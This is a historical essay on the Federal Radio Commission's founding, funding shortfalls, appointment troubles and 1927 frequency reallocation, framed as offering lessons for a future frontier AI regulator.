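# The Federal Radio Commission, 1927 to 1934: a temporary regulator short of money and staff, and its lessons for a frontier AI agency

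## How American radio came to have a one-year commission

The Federal Radio Commission licensed radio stations in the United States from 1927 until 1934, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced it. Congress created the commission in the *Radio Act of 1927* to end interference among broadcasting stations, and expected the heaviest part of that work to take one year. Most of the commission's powers were then to pass to the Secretary of Commerce, who had overseen radio before. The commission's history is useful to anyone planning an agency for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), because Congress gave the commission a hard technical task with very little time or money.

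### Frequencies, channels and whistles

A broadcasting station sends out a carrier wave, a steady oscillation on which the transmitter imprints speech or music. The wave's frequency is the number of oscillations per second, which engineers in the 1920s measured in thousands, or kilocycles (now kilohertz). Many listeners thought instead in wavelengths, which shorten as the frequency rises. American broadcasters used frequencies from 550 kilocycles (a wavelength of about 545 metres) to 1,500 kilocycles (about 200 metres). Channels were 10 kilocycles apart, so the band held 96. An informal agreement left six of these to Canada, which should have left 90 for American stations, but the Federal Radio Commission (1927), in its first annual report, counted 89 wavelengths for 732 stations, or about eight stations to each.

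The spacing matters because two carriers that reach the same receiver mix and produce a third frequency equal to the difference between them. Carriers at 700 and 702 kilocycles differ by 2,000 cycles per second, which listeners hear as a shrill whistle over both programmes. Engineers call this heterodyne interference. Neighbouring channels are 10,000 cycles apart, and after hearing engineers and broadcasters in the spring of 1927, the commission concluded that any narrower spacing would make the whistle audible.

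The transmitters of the time drifted, and when two stations on the same channel drifted apart, listeners heard a whistle at the difference between their frequencies. If one station ran half a kilocycle high and the other half a kilocycle low, the tone was 1,000 cycles. The whistle carried farther than the programmes did. At night, when the upper atmosphere returns radio signals to earth over long distances, stations hundreds of miles apart could spoil each other's reception.

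So someone has to assign each station's power and hours as well as its frequency. Power determines how far a station can be heard and how far it interferes with others. Two stations can use the same channel if they broadcast at different hours. Stations in the same city need wider frequency separation, which the commission put at 50 kilocycles, because a strong local signal drowns out stations on nearby frequencies. Station owners have little reason to settle any of this voluntarily, because the interference from extra power mostly affects other stations' listeners.

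### The lapse of control in 1926

Before 1926 the Commerce Department assigned frequencies under the Radio Act of 1912, which Congress had written with ships and telegraph operators in mind. Herbert Hoover, Secretary of Commerce from 1921, used more authority than the law gave him. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Federal Radio Commission*, a federal appeals court ruled in 1923 that he could not refuse a licence to the Intercity Radio Company. In April 1926 another federal court found that he could not hold the Zenith Radio Corporation, a manufacturer with its own station, to the frequency and hours he had given it. The Attorney General's office agreed in July, and Hoover's department announced that it would license every applicant and stop prescribing hours. Philip Rosen's *The Modern Stentors* (1980) reports that after that the number of stations on the air reached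 719 by the end of December, up from 528 a year earlier, and that federal inspectors found 63 had raised their power and another 62 had changed wavelength. Stations moved to whatever frequency they liked, including Canada's, and some squeezed in between two channels. When the new law took effect, 129 were operating off the authorised channels, and by the Federal Radio Commission's account each of them caused interference on three wavelengths, its own and the nearest regular one on either side.

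Orestes Caldwell, one of the first commissioners, later said that "anarchy reigned in the ether". He was describing a problem he had been appointed to fix, and the inspectors' figures suggest less disorder. By December, 125 stations, roughly one in six of those on the air, had changed frequency or raised their power. But even a minority could disrupt reception widely, because a single signal on a badly chosen frequency could cause interference far away. If Rosen is right, the lapse in regulation was also partly a tactic. The Justice Department had told Hoover informally in early June that he lacked the power to regulate, and both sides kept quiet while Congress was still considering radio bills. Five days after Congress adjourned without passing one, Hoover's department pressed for the advice to be published.

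In November an Illinois judge ordered a Chicago station, WGES, off a wavelength it had jumped to, which was already used by the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, WGN. He reasoned that WGN had been there first and had spent money on its position. If other courts had followed him, the early stations might have come to own their frequencies. In December Congress passed a stopgap resolution, reprinted in a note to the U.S. Code's *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*. It limited new and renewed broadcasting licences to 90 days and made each applicant sign away any claim to a wavelength based on past use. Congress kept the waiver in the Act of 1927.

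### Two bills and a compromise

By then Congress had two bills to reconcile. Representative Wallace White, a Republican from Maine, proposed to leave licensing with the Secretary of Commerce and give him an advisory body. The House passed White's bill by 218 votes to 123 on 15 March 1926, according to the roll-call database Voteview (*69th Congress > House > Vote 26*). Senator Clarence Dill, a Democrat from Washington state, wanted an independent commission to do the licensing. Rosen describes Dill's text as in effect the House bill with "secretary of commerce" replaced by "independent radio commission". The Senate passed Dill's bill on 2 July, a day before the session ended.

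The Senate committee argued that control of radio carried too much power for any one man or administrative department. Joseph Robinson, who led the Senate's Democrats, warned that with the Secretary in charge, President Calvin Coolidge's speeches would get full publicity and his opponents would get none. Coolidge, who had had trouble with the Shipping Board and other commissions, did not want a new one. Senator Hiram Bingham of Connecticut thought a commission would be less efficient than a single official, and Henry Joy, a Detroit industrialist and radio amateur, objected that it would leave the public nobody to "shoot at". Hoover himself offered to split the work between a cabinet officer, who would deal with interference and technical progress, and a commission, which would meet from time to time to decide who could transmit and would keep a check on the Secretary.

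Rosen attributes Dill's bill mainly to the coming presidential election. Hoover was the front-runner for the 1928 Republican nomination, and James Watson, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, wanted it for himself. The magazine Radio Broadcast interpreted the quarrel the same way at the time, calling White's bill the Administration's measure and Dill's the opposition's. But the magazine was not neutral. It praised Hoover's record and described seats on the proposed commission as "feather beds for political casualties". Rosen also argues that Congress deliberately weakened the commission to embarrass Hoover. The one-year clause, at least, has a simpler explanation: it gave each chamber the plan in its own bill, one after the other.

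Negotiators from the two chambers announced that bargain on 21 December 1926. White had been busy with his re-election campaign, and according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Clarence C. Dill*, Dill was the main author of the compromise and persuaded White to accept a one-year commission. The negotiators warned their colleagues that rejecting it would mean no radio law that session. The House agreed at the end of January. In the Senate, Key Pittman of Nevada tried twice on 7 February to send the bill back for further negotiation, but lost 29 to 48 and then 32 to 43, according to Voteview's *69th Congress > Senate > Vote 191* and *Vote 192*. Coolidge signed the bill on 23 February 1927, nine days before that Congress expired, and Congress adjourned without appropriating any money for the commission.

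### The design in the statute

The commission had five members, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. He also named the first chairman, and the members were to elect later ones. Congress divided the country into five zones and allowed no more than one commissioner from each, who had to reside in a state in that zone. The first zone ran from Maine down to Maryland and the District of Columbia, and included Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands. The second consisted of Pennsylvania, Ohio, Michigan and three neighbouring states. The third covered the South as far as Texas and Oklahoma, the fourth covered the Midwest, and the fifth covered everything from the Rocky Mountains to the Pacific, along with Hawaii and Alaska. No more than three commissioners could belong to one party, and none could have a financial interest in making or selling radio apparatus or in operating stations.

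Congress gave the commissioners the terms of office of a permanent body, but not the pay. The first five members were to serve two, three, four, five and six years, so that one seat would fall vacant at a time, and their successors were to serve six years each. Each commissioner was to receive $10,000 for the first year, counted from the commission's first meeting, and after that $30 for each day spent on its business, plus travelling expenses. Congress evidently expected commissioners to work far fewer than the 333 days a year it would have taken to earn $10,000 again at that rate.

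For one year from its first meeting, on 15 March 1927, the commission could classify stations, assign their frequencies, power and hours, make rules against interference, and grant or refuse licences. Under section 5, these powers, but not the power to revoke licences, would then pass to the Secretary of Commerce. The commission would remain, but it would decide only cases that reached it by dispute, referral or appeal. Anyone harmed by the Secretary's decision would have 30 days to appeal, and the commission would hear the case afresh instead of only reviewing the Secretary's reasoning.

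| Task | First year | After the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed licence applications | Commission | Secretary of Commerce |
| Disputed or protested applications | Commission | Commission, on referral by the Secretary |
| Frequencies, power, hours and general rules | Commission | Secretary, with appeal to the commission |
| Revocation of licences | Commission | Commission |
| Receiving applications, inspecting stations, licensing operators, assigning call letters | Secretary | Secretary |

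Under the arrangement in the last row, the commission depended on the Commerce Department even at the height of its powers. Every application went first to the Secretary of Commerce, who had to pass it to the commission at once. His staff in the department's Radio Division examined transmitter operators, inspected stations and reported violations to the commission. He could suspend an operator's licence for up to two years. In an emergency during the first year, if the commission was not in session, he could use all its powers except revocation until the members met and acted.

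Section 11 required whoever held the licensing power to grant an application if "public interest, convenience, or necessity" would be served, and otherwise to give the applicant a hearing. Congress took the phrase from laws on public utilities, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications, but did not define it. Congress also said that licences, frequencies, operating hours and transmitter power should be distributed among the states and communities to give each "fair, efficient, and equitable radio service", and it denied the licensing authority any power of censorship.

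Henry Bellows, another of the first commissioners, told the League of Women Voters in April 1927 that this left him and his colleagues with "a rather appalling responsibility". He said the law forbade them to censor, but there was not room for every station, so choosing among stations amounted to a kind of censorship. The Federal Radio Commission reprinted the speech in its first report.

A licence did not give its holder ownership of the frequency. A broadcasting licence lasted three years at most and could be renewed for up to three years at a time. An applicant whom the commission refused could appeal to the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia. Breaking one of the commission's rules carried a fine of up to $500 for each offence. Breaking the Act, for instance by broadcasting without a licence, could bring a fine of $5,000 and five years in prison, though Congress gave stations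 already licensed under the old law 60 days' grace.

### What people expected after the first year

Few people seem to have expected the commission to be busy in 1928. W. Jefferson Davis, writing in the *Virginia Law Review*, expected the Secretary of Commerce to handle most problems after the first year, while the commission "will probably function only occasionally". The Museum of Broadcast Communications quotes him and calls Congress naive for having thought the same. Caldwell, three months into the job, said his task was to "serve full time for one year in clearing up the radio confusion". Rosen found contemporaries who doubted that able people would take a post that would soon lose its power.

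Davis's forecast depended on a good allocation mostly lasting. But the channels were already full, so giving one station a better frequency or more power would usually worsen reception for another station's listeners. Under section 5, the other station's owner could still send the application to the commission by filing a protest within ten days. Congress extended the licensing year several times, so nobody found out how often owners would have done this.

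## The first year: no appropriation and too few confirmed members

Congress adjourned on 4 March 1927, nine days after Coolidge signed the Radio Act. In that time the President had to nominate five commissioners, the Senate had to confirm them, and both chambers had to fund the new commission. The Senate confirmed only three nominees, and the bill that contained the commission's money did not pass. Congress did not meet again until December, when nearly nine of the commission's twelve months had passed.

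### Five nominees, three confirmations

Coolidge asked Hoover for names, and according to Rosen all five nominees came from Hoover's list. Stanford Hooper, a naval radio officer, had suggested a mix of lawyers, technicians and one businessman who knew the field, and the list came close to that.

Rear Admiral William Bullard of Pennsylvania, the chairman, had run the Navy's radio service from 1912 to 1916 and its communications after the war. Flannery (1995), in *Commissioners of the FCC, 1927-1994*, describes how Bullard stepped in when General Electric was about to sell the British Marconi company exclusive rights to its best long-distance transmitter. His intervention led to the founding of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Colonel John Dillon of San Francisco had inspected stations for the Commerce Department since 1919. Orestes Caldwell of New York, an engineer and technical writer,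 was an editor at McGraw-Hill. Henry Bellows, who had a Harvard doctorate in English, had managed the Minneapolis station WCCO since 1925.

The fifth commissioner, Eugene Sykes, had sat on the Supreme Court of Mississippi. According to a March 1932 account in the trade magazine Broadcasting, when Sykes first called on President Coolidge, he warned him that he was "just a lawyer" and knew nothing about radio. Coolidge answered that he had picked the other four to know about radio and wanted Sykes to keep the commission within the law.

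The nominations came at the start of March. Rosen gives two reasons why the Senate approved only Bullard, Dillon and Sykes. The first is that the responsible committee could not get a quorum in the last days of the session, so the matter had to go to a poll on the Senate floor. The second is resentment of Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce. Dill wanted to keep the Commerce Department's people off the commission, and Rosen writes that Bellows, Caldwell and Dillon all met stiff opposition because senators identified them with Hoover.

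Only Dillon had worked for Hoover's department, and the Senate confirmed him, so closeness to Hoover cannot explain which nominees it dropped. The two it dropped came from the industry, Bellows from a station and Caldwell from the trade press. When Caldwell's name came up again a year later, his critics complained of favouritism towards RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse. Similar suspicions may have counted against both men in 1927.

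After the Senate adjourned, Coolidge gave Bellows and Caldwell recess appointments. A president can make these without the Senate's consent while it is not sitting, and they last until the end of its next session. Recess appointees have the full powers of the office, so the commission had five voting members from the start. But if an office was already vacant while the Senate was sitting, federal law, with some exceptions, barred the Treasury from paying a recess appointee until the Senate confirmed him. The commission's seats had existed since 23 February, when the Senate was still sitting, so Bellows and Caldwell worked without pay.

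Each was going without about $833 a month, on a salary of $10,000 a year. The law only postponed the salary, so a man who stayed until the Senate confirmed him could presumably hope to collect it. Caldwell could stay because McGraw-Hill kept paying him. This was awkward because the company's magazines included *Radio Retailing*, which Caldwell had helped to found, although the Radio Act's ban on financial interests in the radio business did not mention publishers. Dill later attacked him for taking a private salary while in government service, but Rosen points out that Congress had refused to pay him.

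Only four commissioners attended the first meeting, on 15 March. Bullard was on his way home from China and sent instructions by radio for Sykes to take the chair.

### Money without an appropriation

An appropriation is Congress's permission to spend Treasury money on a stated purpose. The administration asked for one promptly. The Budget Bureau's *Federal Radio Commission, supplemental estimate of appropriation for Federal Radio Commission* (1927) carries the date 26 February, three days after the Act became law. It was a request for fiscal 1927, with leave to go on spending the money until 30 June 1928. (The federal fiscal year then ran from 1 July to 30 June and took its number from the year in which it ended.)

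The commission's money was in a deficiency bill, which Congress uses to add to government departments' funds before the year ends, and the bill failed. Rosen blames the rush of the closing days of the session when he describes this episode, but elsewhere he writes that Congress refused the commission its funds. The rush seems the better explanation, because senators who wanted to deny the commission money could have struck out its item without defeating the whole bill.

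Louis Caldwell, the commission's first general counsel (not the commissioner of the same surname), wrote in *Three Years of Federal Radio Commission* (1930) that it had "no appropriation at all" in its first year. It did have some money, because the Radio Act let it draw on what was left of the Commerce Department's appropriation for enforcing the wireless laws. By Rosen's account, Hoover used that provision to transfer $28,313.86 for the rest of fiscal 1927.

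Within days of the first meeting, Sol Bloom, a New York Democrat in the House, called the transfer illegal. He argued that the commission could not lawfully conduct business without a specific appropriation. Hoover and Coolidge ignored him, and Coolidge told Hoover to pay out the money.

Bloom had the weaker case on the facts Rosen gives. Congress had appropriated the money for wireless enforcement, and the Radio Act then allowed the new commission to use it. Rosen nevertheless considers Bloom's argument so persuasive that the commission's own general counsel endorsed it "one year later". But the opinion he cites dates from 12 February 1929, nearly two years after Bloom spoke, and its title concerns the nomination and confirmation of commissioners. The counsel may have discussed the money in passing, but an opinion about who validly held office is weak evidence that Hoover broke the law.

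Hoover's department kept up the arrangement in the next fiscal year. The Federal Radio Commission's second annual report (1928) lists $50,000 from the department's wireless appropriation for July 1927 to January 1928. Meanwhile, according to Flannery, Bullard lobbied the House Appropriations Committee for funds. After Congress returned in December, it voted the commission $52,186 in the First Deficiency Act for fiscal 1928. Louis Caldwell's phrase is therefore accurate for most of the first year, but the commission did get its own appropriation before fiscal 1928 ended.

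Hoover's first transfer gave the commission only about $8,100 a month, and the allotment that followed gave it about $7,100. If the commission kept all of the deficiency money for February to June 1928, it had about $10,400 a month in that period. Paying five commissioners at the full rate would have taken $4,167 a month, well over half of what was available in the second half of 1927. The commission was barred from paying Bellows and Caldwell, which presumably left a little more for clerks.

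The commission spent $92,545 of the $102,186 available for fiscal 1928. Salaries took $83,977, or 91 per cent of spending, while travel cost $5,105, supplies $2,021, communications $744 and printing $698. The other $9,641 went unspent even though the commission was short of staff. The most likely reason is timing. About half of the money came only after Congress had returned in December, and until late March nobody could be sure that the commission would keep its licensing powers, which made it a bad time to recruit. Louis Caldwell started as general counsel on 25 June 1928, five days before the fiscal year closed, and the commission had no regular engineering division until August.

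### Borrowed rooms and a small office force

The commission opened in the Commerce Department's building, in a suite that the department's Bureau of Navigation had vacated. In its first annual report, the Federal Radio Commission (1927) attributed this to a lack of funds and said it had been able to hire only "a small office force". Sam Pickard, who headed the radio division of the Department of Agriculture, joined as acting secretary and took the job permanently on 20 April.

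Rosen adds that Hoover lent equipment and several clerks, while the Museum of Broadcast Communications says the commissioners did their own clerical work. Both are probably true, at least of the early months, because a few clerks could not have kept up with the paperwork.

The commission first had to find out what it was regulating. In a speech to the National Press Club on 30 April, Bullard explained that the applications on file at the Commerce Department recorded only what each station had asked for. Some did not show whether the station was operating. The commission therefore sent every broadcaster a long questionnaire and collected sworn statements, which it combined with reports from the department's inspectors. Bullard reminded his audience that a new body was doing this work "with very limited funds".

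Letters and telegrams also arrived almost daily. At first listeners sent suggestions, but later many wrote on behalf of stations that had enlisted them to campaign for better frequencies or more power. A Commerce Department employee spent several weeks reading 3,000 of these messages and wrote the commissioners a digest.

Short licences added to the commission's work. The licences that took effect on 15 June 1927 ran for only 60 days, and every station had to apply again before they expired. The commission renewed them in August and again on 1 November. After that it mostly extended all licences by general order, a month or two at a time. But it also required every station to file a longer renewal form by 15 January 1928, with new questions about advertising, network connections and the nature of its programmes.

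The commissioners did much of the remaining work themselves. Each took charge of the stations in his own zone. Bellows met the Washington correspondents twice a week. Because of his legal training, Sykes presided at the hearings for dissatisfied stations. The commission held 16 of these hearings by the end of June 1927, and 51 more on applications for better assignments between July 1927 and late March 1928.

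Space remained a problem after money began to arrive. When the commission outgrew the Commerce building, it asked the government's Public Buildings Committee for at least 26 rooms. On 2 July 1928 it moved into 20 rooms in the Interior Department's building, plus three that it could keep until November, and reported that it still did not have enough space.

### Hoover's department and the commission

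Rosen argues that because Congress refused to fund the commission, it "fast became an extension of the Commerce Department", although the Senate had wanted to take radio away from Hoover.

For most of its first year, the commission depended on Hoover's Commerce Department for money, offices and some of its clerks. The department also supplied technical help, and at Hoover's urging the Justice Department lent a lawyer. According to Rosen, William Terrell, the head of the Commerce Department's Radio Division, even monitored the commission's meetings in secret.

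It is more doubtful that the lack of money caused this. Congress had written much of the dependence into the Act when it left inspections and other routine work with the Secretary. A well-funded commission would still have needed his inspectors to tell it whether a station was keeping to its frequency. Hoover had also recommended the commissioners before the deficiency bill failed, and Rosen himself believes Hoover chose men committed to his system. The commissioners did keep to his policies on the limits of the broadcast band and the 10-kilocycle spacing, but only after four days of public hearings, at which the engineers and manufacturers who spoke largely supported both.

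Rosen's account of the following years raises another difficulty for his argument that a lack of money made the commission follow Hoover's policies. From 1928 the commission had its own appropriation, a growing staff and, he writes, a new confidence in resisting Congress, yet it kept following the practices that Hoover's department had developed. The commissioners' own opinions and the engineering case for the policies are more likely causes.

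In the spring of 1927, the failed appropriation left Hoover to decide whether the commission could operate at all. He was running for president and had good reason to want radio reception to improve, so he funded it. A Commerce Secretary who resented losing his licensing powers could have stopped the commission's work by doing nothing.

### Deaths, a resignation and the wait for the Senate

The commission kept all five of its first members for nearly seven months, until Dillon died on 8 October 1927. The second annual report gives that date, and so does Rosen. A few pages earlier, though, Rosen mistakenly places the death only a month after the commission organised, which would have left it a member short while it was reassigning the country's stations. By October the reassignment had been in force since June, and the commission had authorised its members to tour their zones in late summer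 to find out how well it was working. It based changes in Dillon's zone, the fifth, on an inspection trip by Bellows, who came from the fourth.

Bellows resigned on 31 October, having served without a salary for seven and a half months, not the eighteen that Flannery gives. Rosen attributes his departure to the financial strain. Flannery wonders whether Bellows's insistence on public service in programmes contributed, but the lack of a salary seems enough to explain it.

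Coolidge gave the seat to Pickard the next day, and Carl Butman succeeded Pickard as secretary. On 14 November Harold Lafount, a civil engineer from Salt Lake City who had manufactured receivers, took Dillon's place. Pickard and Lafount had recess appointments because the Senate was still away. Lafount had a better claim to be paid than Bellows did, because Lafount's seat had fallen vacant during the recess. The commission was back to five members for ten days, until Bullard died of a heart attack on 24 November.

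In the winter that followed, vacant seats and unconfirmed members had different effects, though accounts tend not to distinguish them. A vacancy left the commission with one fewer vote and a zone without its own commissioner. An unconfirmed member could vote like any other, but he might go unpaid, and the Senate could still reject him.

| Period | Confirmed members | Serving without confirmation | Vacant seats |
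|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March to 8 October 1927 | Bullard, Dillon, Sykes | Bellows, Caldwell | None |
| 8 to 31 October | Bullard, Sykes | Bellows, Caldwell | Fifth zone |
| 1 to 13 November | Bullard, Sykes | Caldwell, Pickard | Fifth zone |
| 14 to 24 November | Bullard, Sykes | Caldwell, Lafount, Pickard | None |
| 24 November 1927 to 28 March 1928 | Sykes | Caldwell, Lafount, Pickard | Second zone |
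| 29 March | Sykes | Caldwell, Lafount, Pickard, Robinson | None |
| 30 March | All five | None | None |

Except for the night between Bellows's resignation and Pickard's appointment, the commission never had more than one vacancy at a time. Louis Caldwell wrote that Senate delays had left it with three members or fewer for considerable periods. His description fits the first year only if he was counting just confirmed members, though he may have had later gaps in mind.

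The second zone had no commissioner for eighteen weeks after Bullard's death. After the Senate reconvened in December, Coolidge could no longer fill the seat by recess appointment.

Sykes was the only confirmed member for just over four months. Rosen writes that this made the commission lack confidence in its own authority, even when all its seats were full. According to the dates in the annual report, there was only one day, 29 March 1928, when the commission had five members and only Sykes was confirmed. Rosen's broader point is still plausible, because from late November three of the four votes belonged to men the Senate might still reject, and they were deciding what valuable stations could do. They nevertheless continued to hold hearings and change assignments.

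The licensing year ended on 15 March 1928, and the Senate had still not approved the members awaiting confirmation. It took up their nominations only after Congress renewed the commission's powers on 28 March. Dill and Representative Edwin Davis of Tennessee had spent much of the month attacking Orestes Caldwell for his supposed bias toward the big radio companies. Coolidge chose Ira Robinson, a former chief justice of West Virginia, for Bullard's seat. Engineers and others in the industry objected that Robinson had no technical experience, and the Navy Department wanted the seat to go to another naval officer.

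Most senators concluded that a long fight would only weaken the commission further. On 30 March they confirmed all four men, Caldwell by 36 votes to 35 according to Flannery. This gave the commission five confirmed members for the first time, a year and fifteen days after its first meeting. On 5 April the members elected Robinson, who had been a commissioner for a week, as chairman.

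## The reallocation of June 1927

On 15 June 1927, three months after its first meeting, the commission moved almost every broadcasting station in the United States to a new frequency. It tried to find room for all 732 stations. Reception improved in New York, Chicago and other large cities, but listeners who lived far from a station often heard whistles. The commission spent the next nine months making corrections.

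### The hearings

The commission began with four days of public hearings, from 29 March to 1 April. It invited general proposals for reducing interference and declined to consider individual stations' claims. The Federal Radio Commission's first annual report names 46 participants. General Electric, Westinghouse, American Telephone and Telegraph and the National Association of Broadcasters all sent representatives. Other participants included Alfred Goldsmith, who chaired the consulting engineers of the new National Broadcasting Company (NBC) network; J. H. Dellinger of the Bureau of Standards, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory; Morris Ernst, for the American Civil Liberties Union; and Louis Caldwell, the *Chicago Tribune*'s attorney and the commission's future general counsel. Messere's *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927*, a study of outside pressures on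 the commission, cites the historian Robert McChesney's finding that engineers with company ties dominated the testimony, and the names in the annual report largely support it.

The commission could have created more channels in two ways. Extending the broadcast band from 1,500 to 2,000 kilocycles would have added 50. Reducing the spacing between channels from 10 kilocycles to 7 would have fitted about 136 into the existing band instead of 96. Either change would have lowered the average number of stations per channel from about eight to between five and six.

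The industry opposed both widening the broadcast band and narrowing the spacing between frequencies, for good practical reasons. According to Thomas White's *Building the Broadcast Band*, a history of how American stations got their frequencies, many receivers of the mid-1920s could not tune even to the top of the existing band, so a station above 1,500 kilocycles would have had few listeners. The Commerce Department had also tried 7.5-kilocycle spacing in 1925 without success. On 5 April the commission set the higher frequencies aside for experiments. The speakers agreed that many stations would have to share a frequency by broadcasting at different hours.

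### Canada's channels and the temporary permits

In the questionnaire it sent to every station, the commission asked in particular what service the station had given the public and what it planned to offer. The commission would need this information to decide which stations deserved the better frequencies. In the meantime it dealt with the stations that were plainly on the wrong frequencies, removing all 41 American stations it found on Canada's six channels or close enough to interfere with them.

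The next deadline was the night of 24 April, when the 60 days' grace for stations with old licences ended. After that, their owners risked fines and prison if they broadcast without a new one. The commission was nowhere near ready to license 732 stations, so it gave a temporary permit to every station that held an old licence and had applied for a new one in time. The permit lasted until the commission decided on the application.

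The permits also let the commission impose some order, since each one named a regular channel and a maximum power. The 129 stations that had been operating between channels had to move onto one to get a permit. Where the nearest channel was too crowded, the commission chose another elsewhere in the band. It also reduced the power of some stations in residential districts. All this required little staff, because the commission did not have to judge any station's merits and an owner who refused the terms would have been broadcasting illegally.

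Keeping stations on their channels was harder. The commission ordered them to stay within half a kilocycle of their assigned frequency. They also had to announce the frequency twice a day and their call letters every 15 minutes, so that inspectors and listeners could tell which station had strayed. But White writes that the whistle disappears only when two carriers are within about a twentieth of a kilocycle of each other. Two stations on the same channel could obey the rule and still be a full kilocycle apart, about twenty times too far, and most stations had trouble meeting even that standard. A quartz crystal could hold a transmitter much steadier, but Rosen reports that only 25 broadcasters had one when the commission took over.

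### Eight stations to a channel

The commission announced the new assignments on 24 May. It had planned for them to take effect on 1 June but gave stations two more weeks to adjust their equipment. All 732 stations stayed on the air, so the average was still about eight per channel. By 1 July the commission counted 698 licensed stations on 90 channels, an average of 7.8. Many stations shared broadcasting hours with others, so fewer than eight would normally have been on a channel at once.

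The plan helped cities most. New York and Chicago had more than 100 stations between them, and in some places stations in the same community had been operating 10, 5 or even 2 kilocycles apart. The commission put stations in the same community at least 50 kilocycles apart. The band had only 20 frequencies at that spacing, so in the most crowded cities several stations had to take turns on each frequency.

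Orestes Caldwell compared the reallocation to repacking a lumber bin, which looks full when the boards are thrown in carelessly but holds considerably more when they are stacked. The comparison was accurate for stations that had been operating between channels, because moving each of them onto a single channel freed the neighbouring one. But this could not help when several stations broadcast on the same frequency at the same time.

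A listener in Chicago could usually ignore distant stations on the same frequency as a local one, because the local signal overpowered them. Most of the interference had come from other Chicago stations close on the dial, and wider spacing fixed that. A farmer in Wyoming, however, might have no station nearby. At night he depended on stations hundreds of miles away, and two on the same frequency could reach him at about the same strength. Even if he couldn't make out the second programme, he would hear the whistle, which White says carried an estimated ten times farther than the programme. Spreading out the city stations did not help him, because each one moved to a frequency that stations in other cities were also using.

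In principle, engineers could remove the whistle by holding both carriers at exactly the same frequency. WDRC, a small station in New Haven, tried to match a station in Columbus, Ohio, that was 500 miles away and ten times as powerful. It installed a receiver five miles outside New Haven, and an operator adjusted the transmitter until the whistle stopped. In January 1928 the magazine Radio Broadcast described the experiment and warned that it worked only while the operator stayed alert. Two Massachusetts stations had used a telephone wire to keep their frequencies matched, but the magazine estimated that doing this nationwide would take five years and then cost perhaps $20 million a year to maintain.

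### What listeners heard

When the commission issued the new licences, it predicted much better reception "within a very few weeks". Complaints "deluged" it immediately. In its second annual report, from October 1928, the commission called reception after the change "far from satisfactory". It said the plan had markedly reduced interference in the larger cities, but whistles were still ruining reception in rural areas "and indeed in all parts of the country".

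Radio Broadcast published some similar complaints. A reader in Wyoming wrote that the commission had put strong stations near the east coast on the same frequencies as strong stations on the west coast. He thought the stations probably did not disturb each other's home audiences, but their signals met over the Rocky Mountains and spoiled each other there. The commission had also ordered KOA in Denver, on which the whole state relied, to halve its power after seven in the evening. George Madtes, radio editor of the Youngstown Vindicator in Ohio, had no doubt that the plan had helped New York and Chicago. But Youngstown depended on stations in Cleveland, Pittsburgh and Akron, all within fifty miles, and two of the four main ones were "almost invariably useless at night".

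The magazine had long campaigned for clear channels for the leading stations, so it had a reason to print letters like these, but they agree with the commission's own account. Madtes's letter suggests that the trouble reached beyond remote farms, since people in a sizeable city could lose a station less than fifty miles away.

### The 400 stations

The commissioners had reason to expect this. In their minutes for 21 May, three days before they announced the assignments, they recorded that no plan could end the interference unless it eliminated at least 400 stations at the outset. They said the same in public when they issued the licences. Closing 400 would have left 332 stations, or fewer than four per channel.

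Sykes later explained the decision to a House committee. The commissioners had concluded that they should first "see if it were possible to let all of these stations live". He said that if they had refused 150 or 200 licences, owners would have brought so many lawsuits, and possibly won so many temporary injunctions, that practically the whole broadcast band would have been tied up. A temporary injunction is a court order that preserves the existing situation until the judge decides the case. It could have kept a station on its old frequency for months, during which the commission could not have reassigned the frequency.

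Sykes was defending the commission to congressmen who wanted to know why it had achieved so little, so his testimony needs support from earlier evidence. The first annual report provides some, noting that Congress had given the commission no means of buying out or condemning stations and that nobody knew what limits the courts would place on the new law. The commission also prepared for appeals from the start. On 26 May it offered hearings, with sworn witnesses and a shorthand record for use in court, to every station that had not received the assignment it wanted.

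Closing hundreds of stations would therefore have meant offering hundreds of hearings. The commission held 67 between late May 1927 and late March 1928, and at that rate 400 would have taken about five years. Rosen quotes Dill, the main author of the Radio Act, attacking the "cowards and dullards" on the commission in early 1928 for failing to develop a policy for reducing the number of stations. White, who had sponsored the House bill, also wanted stations closed, but his and Dill's own law gave the commission no quick way to close them.

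Messere suggests that insecure appointments and lack of funds may have made the commissioners reluctant to "rock the boat". The appointments are a weak explanation for a decision made in May 1927, because the Senate had already confirmed Bullard, Dillon and Sykes, who could outvote the other two. The lack of money is more convincing because it increased the legal risk. The commission had no lawyer of its own and would have had to fight many lawsuits with whatever help the Justice Department could spare. In July 1928, when it had a general counsel and enough confirmed members to sit in two panels, it heard about 110 stations in two weeks, but it forced or persuaded only 62 stations to leave the air that summer. More money would have sped up hearings but would not have removed the owners' right to contest a refusal.

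Critics in Congress, especially from the South and West, accused the commission of favouring large eastern broadcasters. Favouritism does not explain why it let so many small stations survive. The large broadcasters had much to gain from closures, because a powerful station could reach listeners hundreds of miles away if nobody else was using its frequency.

The accusation fits the choice of frequencies better. Stations wanted the lower ones, which carried farther along the ground and which more receivers could pick up. The first annual report lists 15 requests for better terms that the commission decided by the end of June, 11 of them from in or around New York. The commission refused 11 of the 15, including those from Zenith's station, WJAZ, whose court case had undermined Hoover's authority in 1926, and WGES, which an Illinois judge had ordered off its wavelength later that year. White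 writes that most stations that had started up or changed frequency during the lapse in regulation did relatively badly in the new assignments. The commission seems to have preferred older stations that had stayed on their frequencies. This helped the big companies, which owned many of the oldest stations.

It was also what many listeners had asked for. The Commerce Department's digest of 3,000 letters and telegrams found frequent support for dividing stations into big and little ones and giving the big ones the more desirable frequencies.

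Fear of lawsuits best explains why the commission failed to cut stations, and its lack of money made that fear more reasonable. Favouritism, or at least a preference for established stations, had more influence on where the commission put them.

### Corrections before the Davis Amendment

The commission expected to make changes. Caldwell explained in June that most stations sent out stronger signals in some directions than in others, so only experience could show which could share a channel. From mid-July any station could file a sworn complaint about another's interference. The complaint had to describe at least two occasions, with the time, the type of receiver, and the names and addresses of the people who had heard the interference. This saved the commission money because the stations collected the evidence.

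The commission also encouraged owners to merge, with two or more stations sharing a transmitter but keeping their call letters. Between March 1927 and June 1928, 47 stations voluntarily surrendered their licences, but the commission approved 32 new ones, so the net reduction was only 15.

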